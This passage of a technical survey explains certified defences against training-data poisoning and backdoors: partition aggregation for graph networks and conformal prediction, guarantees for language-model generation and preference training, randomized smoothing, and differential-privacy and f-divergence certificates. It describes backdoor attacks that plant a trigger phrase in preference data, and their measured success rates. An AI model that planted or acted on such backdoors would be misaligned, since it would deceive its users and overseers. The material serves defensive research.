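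They also compared ST-GPA with LabelCert on two-class Cora-ML, where labels are so scarce that partitioning is at a disadvantage. With 5% of the labels flipped, certified accuracy was 66.5% for ST-GPA and 68.7% for LabelCert, but this difference means little because ST-GPA's result varied by 17.8 points between runs. With 10% flipped, ST-GPA had 36.2% and LabelCert 32.6%. ST-GPA certifies an ensemble of ordinary GNNs, while LabelCert certifies a single infinitely wide network. ST-GPA's label certificate also scales to much larger graphs, and the largest one tested had 169,343 nodes.

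The structure results are less impressive. An accuracy of about 76% is only a few points above the MLP's 74.0% on Cora-ML or 73.1% on PubMed, a larger citation graph. The lead shrinks with every additional edge the attacker may change, and once certified accuracy falls below the MLP's, the MLP is the better choice. It is also unclear how much the real edges contribute. A GCN with no edges is the same as an MLP in this setup, and ten edges among 2,810 papers are close to none. A stricter comparison would apply the same self-training to a graph with no real edges, since structure poisoning could not affect that model either.

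Li and colleagues had already used partitioning to certify GNNs in a paper at CVPR 2025, a computer vision conference. Their guarantees cover an attacker who can change edges, nodes and features but not labels. Gosch and colleagues ran Li's code with 60 partitions, the most that memory allowed, and found that its certified accuracy against structure poisoning was below the MLP's on every dataset. ST-GPA did better than the MLP on the same data. However, Gosch and colleagues were testing a rival method, and the two methods used different GNNs. Li and colleagues also assume a stronger attacker, and an MLP is not immune to changed features. Gosch and colleagues reply that the feature guarantee works only for classifying whole graphs, not individual nodes.

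ST-GPA offers no protection if the attacker can change features, and it relies on neighbours usually sharing a class. On synthetic graphs, the certificates began to help when 60% of edges joined nodes of the same class and gave strong results above 70%. In the citation graph Cora, 81% of edges join nodes of the same class. Generating pseudo-edges is too computationally demanding for the largest graphs. On small graphs, protecting against both attacks at once limits the ensemble to about ten models, which leaves almost no certified accuracy against even one poisoned label or edge.

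Nobody knows how tight these certificates are. An attack designed for a single GCN barely affected the ensemble, but it was not adapted to partitioning, and an adapted attack might do more damage.

### Prediction sets that poisoning cannot change

Voting can also protect models that give more than one answer. A conformal prediction set is a set of labels built to contain the true one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. For a blurry photo, the set might be "cat" and "dog". To build these sets, the developer reserves some labelled images, called calibration data, and uses the trained model to score how well each image's true label fits it. The developer then picks a threshold that about 90% of these scores reach. For a new image, the set contains every label whose score reaches the threshold.

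An attacker can poison the training data to distort the scores, or the calibration data to shift the threshold. Scholten and Günnemann certify two properties of each prediction set. A set is coverage reliable if no attack within the budget can remove a label from it, and size reliable if no such attack can add one.

To protect the training data, Günnemann's group trains a separate model on each partition and bases a label's score on its share of the votes. Each poisoned item can change at most one vote. But poisoned items can also change the scores of the calibration images, and therefore the threshold. To account for this, the group computes the highest and lowest possible score for every calibration image, uses these to derive the highest and lowest possible threshold, and checks whether any label's score could cross it.

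To protect the calibration data, they split it into partitions as well. Each partition yields its own threshold and prediction set, and a label enters the final set if it appears in enough of these sets. With 22 partitions and a 90% target, their rule requires a label to appear in at least 18. A label that appears in all 22 stays in the final set if an attacker removes it from four of them, but not from five, so the coverage guarantee holds for at most four poisoned calibration images. Adding a label is harder for the attacker, since one that appears in only two sets would need to appear in 16 more.

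Scholten and Günnemann tested this on CIFAR-10 with a standard image network, ResNet18, and a 90% target:

| Poisoned data | Partitions | Average set size | Measured coverage | Sets proved coverage reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 22 | 0.94 | 90.2% | over 93% against 4 poisoned images |
| Training | 100 | 3.18 | 90.7% | over 34% against 4 |
| Both | 100 training, 40 calibration | 3.41 | 92% | over 31% against 3 in each |

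Over 87% of the sets were still size reliable against 15 poisoned calibration images. The results for calibration data are strong, but empty sets make them look slightly better than they are. The average size is below 1, which means that at least 6% of the sets are empty, and an empty set counts as coverage reliable because it has no labels to remove.

Protecting the training data has much greater drawbacks, because the sets become over three times as large and about two-thirds of them have no coverage guarantee against four poisoned images. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, splitting the training data ten ways cut each model's accuracy from at least 70% to about 30%, and the average set contained more than 42 labels. Starting from models pretrained on ImageNet, a large public image collection, reduced the average to about 18 labels with 100 partitions, but the guarantee does not cover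 the pretraining data.

Scholten and Günnemann also give a proof that splitting the calibration data preserves the 90% coverage rate when there is no attack. The proof looks incomplete because it treats the separate prediction sets as independent. They all concern the same test image, and many of them can miss the correct label of a difficult image at once. Measured coverage was still at or above the target in all three settings.

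### Certifying generated text

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) applies partition aggregation to language models. The models vote on the next token (a word or piece of a word), add the winner to the text, and vote again. One changed token can alter everything after it, so the guarantee for a passage covers only as much poisoning as its least robust token can withstand.

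Ghitu and Wicker also distinguish between preventing any change to the text and preventing a particular harmful output. The second guarantee can be much stronger. In the vote of 50, 20 and 10 described earlier, an attacker needs 16 poisoned items to make "theory" win but 21 to make "graphics" win. A harmful phrase that starts with few or no votes is even harder to produce.

Their largest experiment was on software agents that choose which tool to call. They split 50,000 examples among 500 copies of a one-billion-parameter model and fine-tuned each copy on 100 examples. For the median test request, an attacker would have to poison 249 examples, about 0.5% of the data, to make the ensemble produce a different valid tool call, which is close to the maximum that 500 votes can certify. The guarantee applies whether or not the original call was correct. The ensemble chose the right tool 67% of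 the time, up from 40% without fine-tuning.

A response took 150 seconds on one graphics processor, versus 0.3 seconds for a single model. Running all the copies in parallel would remove most of the delay. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made responses about six times faster, but lowered accuracy to 54% and the median guarantee to 163 examples.

Ghitu and Wicker also certified preference training, which teaches a model which of two answers people prefer. They used 20 partitions and models of one to four billion parameters. With plain vote counting, they proved that nine poisoned examples could not change the first token for 46% of prompts with the best model and 10% with the worst. In a separate test, they poisoned 10% of the preference data to make models mention a chosen name or topic after a trigger phrase. The attack succeeded up to 48.9% of the time on single models but less than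 6% of the time on the ensembles, even though the certificates cover far less poisoning than this. All of these guarantees apply only to data used after pretraining, not to backdoors planted in the pretraining text.

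## Guarantees from added randomness

Partition aggregation limits an attacker because each poisoned item reaches only one voter. Randomized smoothing instead averages predictions over many random changes to the input, so one small deliberate change has little effect on the result.

### Smoothing a single input

To classify a photo, a smoothed classifier makes many copies, adds random noise to each, runs an ordinary classifier on all of them and returns the most frequent answer. Suppose that answer is "cat", with probability $p$. An attacker who alters the photo shifts all the noisy copies by the same amount. If the shift is small compared with the noise, the copies look much as they did before. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that after a change of total size $\|\delta\|$, the probability of "cat" is still at least

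$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \|\delta\|/\sigma\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If $p = 0.9$ and $\sigma = 0.25$, a change of size 0.2 leaves "cat" with a probability of at least 68%. The bound stays above one half, which guarantees the prediction, for any change smaller than 0.32.

The proof uses no information about the classifier except $p$, so it assumes the least robust classifier with that $p$, which predicts "cat" on exactly the noisy copies that the attack makes rarest. A real network may be much more robust.

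The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, and the same network run once without noise may still be easy to fool. The certificate is probabilistic because the defender estimates $p$ from a finite number of noisy copies. Increasing $\sigma$ extends the guarantee to larger changes but makes the images harder to recognise.

### Noise on some pixels or nodes

*Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2023) adapts randomized smoothing to attackers who can change only a few pixels of an image or a few nodes of a graph. Its certificate covers attacks at test time and assumes that the training data has not been poisoned.

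Ordinary smoothing adds noise to the whole image, even if the attacker can change only three pixels. Ablation instead hides randomly chosen pixels completely. Hierarchical smoothing chooses each pixel with probability $p_s$ and adds noise only to the chosen ones. It also adds a marker to each pixel showing whether it was chosen, and the classifier trains on these markers too.

If the attacker changes $r$ pixels, all of them receive noise with probability $p_s^r$. When that happens, the noise can mask the attack, and an ordinary smoothing certificate applies to those $r$ pixels. If even one attacked pixel receives no noise, its altered value is plainly visible, so the proof assumes that the attacker controls the answer. The probability of this is

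$$\Delta = 1 - p_s^r.$$

The proof subtracts $\Delta$ from the probability of the predicted class, rescales what remains, and applies the ordinary certificate to the result. With Gaussian noise, the prediction withstands any change to at most $r$ pixels with total size $\epsilon$ if

$$\epsilon < \sigma\left(\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{p-\Delta}{1-\Delta}\right) - \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{1}{2(1-\Delta)}\right)\right).$$

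Suppose $p_s = 0.85$, the attacker can change three pixels, and the classifier answers "cat" on 95% of the noisy copies. All three pixels receive noise with probability 0.61, so $\Delta$ is 0.39. If $\sigma = 0.5$, the certificate covers changes up to about 0.25, whereas ordinary smoothing with the same $\sigma$ and 95% would cover changes up to 0.82. Hierarchical smoothing with this $p_s$ leaves about 150 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image clean, and it is worthwhile only if these pixels help the classifier enough to make up the difference, for instance by letting it cope with much stronger noise.

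The choice of $p_s$ also limits how many pixels the certificate can cover. With five attacked pixels, $0.85^5$ is about 0.44, so the proof assumes that the attacker controls more than half of the noisy copies. It then fails even if the classifier answers "cat" every time.

Scholten and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with a ResNet50, a standard image network that is 94% accurate without smoothing. In the main experiment, the attacker could change three pixels by a total of 0.35. They also tested a graph attention network (GAT), a GNN that learns how much weight to give each neighbour, on Cora-ML, where it was about 80% accurate without smoothing. Here the attacker could delete up to 40 recorded words from one paper. The graph noise mostly deletes words. In one setting, it deleted each word in a chosen paper with probability 88% and added each missing word with probability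 0.6%.

In 2023 experiments on small benchmarks, they tried many noise settings for each method and plotted certified accuracy against clean accuracy. Ordinary noise gave higher clean accuracy than ablation but weaker guarantees. Hierarchical smoothing offered better combinations than either, especially against large changes to a few pixels or nodes. It has no advantage if the attacker can alter every node, because the best choice is then to add noise everywhere, which is ordinary smoothing. Each certificate used 10,000 noisy copies and had up to a 1% chance of being wrong.

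### Training as a random procedure

Smoothing can also defend against poisoning if the training set is treated as part of the input. The defender makes training random, for example by sampling the data or adding noise to the updates, so one dataset can produce many models. The smoothed prediction is the most likely answer over these models. Certifying this prediction requires a bound on how far poisoning can shift the distribution of models.

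Differential privacy provides such a bound. Researchers developed it to limit what a published result reveals about any one person's record. It does this by requiring that changing a few records barely changes the distribution of results. This also limits what a poisoner can achieve with a few records.

The usual private training method is DP-SGD. At each step, it includes each training image in the batch independently with a small probability. It shortens any image's gradient that exceeds a maximum length, then sums the gradients and adds Gaussian noise. A poisoned image therefore takes part in few steps, and its effect on each is limited and partly hidden by noise.

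In May 2026, Aman Saxena, Jan Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann used differential privacy to certify robustness to backdoor attacks, in *Provable Robustness Against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*. A proof for backdoors has to cover random training and random test-time noise together. QPCert also covers backdoors, but only for very wide networks.

### The privacy profile

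Let $M(X)$ be the random outcome of the whole procedure on input $X$, and let $X'$ be any version of $X$ within the attack budget. The privacy profile is the function

$$\delta(\varepsilon) = \sup_{X,\,X'}\;\sup_{A}\;\Big(\Pr[M(X)\in A] - e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(X')\in A]\Big),$$

where $A$ ranges over all sets of outcomes. If an outcome has probability $q$ before the attack, its probability afterwards is at least $e^{-\varepsilon}(q - \delta(\varepsilon))$. This holds for every $\varepsilon$, including negative values, so the prover can use whichever gives the strongest bound.

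Let $p_1$ be a lower bound on the probability of the predicted class and $p_2$ an upper bound on that of the runner-up, both without an attack. Theorem 4.1 of Saxena and colleagues certifies the prediction if

$$\min_i\left[\max_{\varepsilon} e^{-\varepsilon}\big(p_1-\delta_i(\varepsilon)\big) + \max_{\varepsilon} e^{-\varepsilon}\big(1-p_2-\delta_i(\varepsilon)\big)\right] > 1.$$

The left-hand term in the brackets is the lowest probability the predicted class can have after the attack. The right-hand term is the lowest probability that the runner-up is not chosen. If they add up to more than 1, the predicted class remains more likely than the runner-up.

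Each value of the index $i$ stands for one type of attack. For instance, an attacker with a budget of two can add two images, remove two, or add one and remove one. Each type has its own profile $\delta_i$, and the prediction must pass the test for all of them. Checking the types separately gives a tighter certificate than using one profile for all, but a budget of $R$ changes requires $R+1$ checks.

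A simple mechanism shows why the full profile matters. Suppose an attack within the budget can multiply or divide the probability of any outcome by at most $e \approx 2.72$ (pure differential privacy at level 1), and the class probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. At $\varepsilon = 1$, $\delta$ is zero and each term is $0.9/e \approx 0.33$. The sum is 0.66, so this point of the profile alone does not certify the prediction.

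At $\varepsilon = -1$, $\delta$ is about 0.63 and each term is $e \times (0.9 - 0.63) \approx 0.73$. The sum is about 1.46, which is above 1, so the prediction is certified. The improvement comes from bounding the total probability of the other answers, which is 0.1. An attack can multiply this by at most 2.72, to 0.27, so the predicted class keeps at least 0.73.

Profiles also make it practical to combine many random steps. A DP-SGD run has thousands of steps, which makes the direct method of proof behind ordinary smoothing very hard to use. Privacy researchers have already written software that combines the profiles of separate steps numerically. Saxena and colleagues used Google's library to do this, treating test-time noise as one more step.

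### Results for private training

For CIFAR-10 and MNIST, Saxena and colleagues began with a ResNet18 pretrained on ImageNet, so their guarantees do not cover the pretraining data. The attacker could add or remove training images, and changing a label counted as two changes, one removal and one addition. In the main poisoning experiment, they ran DP-SGD for eight passes through the data, with batches of about 128 images and noise three times the maximum gradient length.

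They observed that with these settings, each step behaves almost like simple Gaussian noise, which allows a rough estimate of the guarantee. On CIFAR-10, a prediction on which 90% of random training runs agree would withstand about 26 added or removed images out of 50,000, and one with 99% agreement about 48. These numbers are far below the hundreds of label flips that EnsembleCert certified for very wide networks, but DP-SGD protects the images as well as the labels.

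Longer training weakens the guarantee because each poisoned image is used in more steps. By the same estimate, doubling the number of passes divides the budget by about 1.4. The defender must therefore balance the accuracy gained from more training against the robustness lost.

Shijie Liu and colleagues certified DP-SGD against poisoning in 2023, using a different measure of privacy. Saxena and colleagues found an error in that proof. Liu and colleagues had assumed that $R$ poisoned images together could shift the sum of gradients only as far as one image could, but they can shift it up to $R$ times as far. The published method could therefore overstate robustness. Saxena and colleagues derived a corrected version, and their own analysis gave higher certified accuracy than the earlier approach.

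The main drawback is the amount of computation. The defender has to train many separate models with DP-SGD to estimate the class probabilities, but can train them in advance and in parallel. The guarantee holds for the most likely answer over all possible training runs, so a developer who trains one model with DP-SGD and deploys it does not get this guarantee for that model's predictions.

### Adding test-time noise to partition aggregation

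Saxena and colleagues also combined partition aggregation with test-time noise. They treat the ensemble as a random procedure that picks one of $N$ partitions and uses the model trained on it. If poisoning affects $R$ partitions, the procedure picks an affected one with probability $R/N$. When the test-time noise has profile $\delta_b$, the combined profile is

$$\delta_c(\varepsilon) = \frac{R}{N} + \Big(1-\frac{R}{N}\Big)\,\delta_b(\varepsilon).$$

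For example, suppose that 100 models classify noisy copies of a photo and 90% of their answers are "cat". Poisoning ten partitions can reduce this share to 80%. If the attacker also changes the photo by half the standard deviation of the noise, the share is still at least 69%, so the prediction is still "cat".

This version takes much less compute than DP-SGD because the defender trains only $N$ models and can use them for every test image. Saxena and colleagues tested it with 100 partitions on CIFAR-10 and with 100 and 130 on MNIST, and compared it with DP-SGD plus test-time noise. They trained the models on noisy images because the models have to classify noisy images. Both the noise and the small partitions reduce accuracy.

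### A more general framework

In October 2026, Rose and Oprea at Northeastern University published *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, which covers more kinds of attack. Their method sets separate limits on the number of poisoned examples, the change to each one's features, the change to its label, and the change to the test input. Saxena and colleagues mostly count added and removed examples, but they also treat a special case in which the attacker makes small changes to images.

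The defender draws a random sample of $k$ training examples, called a bag, adds noise to their features and sometimes to their labels, and trains a model. The defender repeats this thousands of times, then takes a vote of the models' predictions on noisy copies of the test input. The learning algorithm does not need to be private.

An f-divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. Rose and Oprea mainly use a family called hockey-stick divergences, which contain the same information as a privacy profile. To bound the effect of an attack, they group the possible bags by how many poisoned examples they contain, bound the divergence for each group, and average the bounds.

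Suppose 1% of the training images are poisoned and each bag holds 100 images. About 63% of bags then contain at least one poisoned image. An earlier certificate for bagging without noise assumes that one poisoned image is enough to control the model, so it gives no guarantee here. Now suppose the attack can change each poisoned image by at most one standard deviation of the added noise. Averaged over the bags, the attack can then shift the probability of any class by at most 0.29. A class with 80% of the votes keeps at least 51%, so the prediction is certified.

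One experiment tested classifiers that tell the digits 1 and 7 apart under a backdoor attack. The attacker could change 2% of the training images (about 260 of 13,007) and the test image, each by a size of up to 1. The new method kept a certified accuracy of over 45%. RAB, an earlier method that adds noise to the whole training set without sampling, had no useful certified accuracy left when 0.5% of the images were poisoned. RAB's certificate covers only a limited total change to the training set. 260 changes of size 1 have a combined size of about 16, the square root of 260, while the noise in this experiment had a standard deviation of at most 1.

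The advantage from limiting the size of each change fades quickly as the limit increases. On MNIST, the advantage was large when each image could change by 1, but when it could change by 2, the guarantee was almost the same as for bagging alone. Adding noise to labels helped only in tasks with two classes, because a wrong label harms training more than a slightly noisy image does.

The defender also has to train 10,000 models for MNIST or 1,000 for CIFAR-10. There is then at most a 0.1% chance that even one certificate for the test set is wrong.

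Rose and Oprea rederive the formula for partition aggregation with test-time noise, but count affected partitions instead of poisoned images. The two counts can differ because replacing one image can affect two partitions. Their own framework covers attackers who replace training examples but, unlike Saxena and colleagues' DP-SGD certificate, not attackers who add or remove them. They compare the two approaches only mathematically and use other methods as baselines in their experiments, so it is not clear which gives the stronger guarantee in practice.
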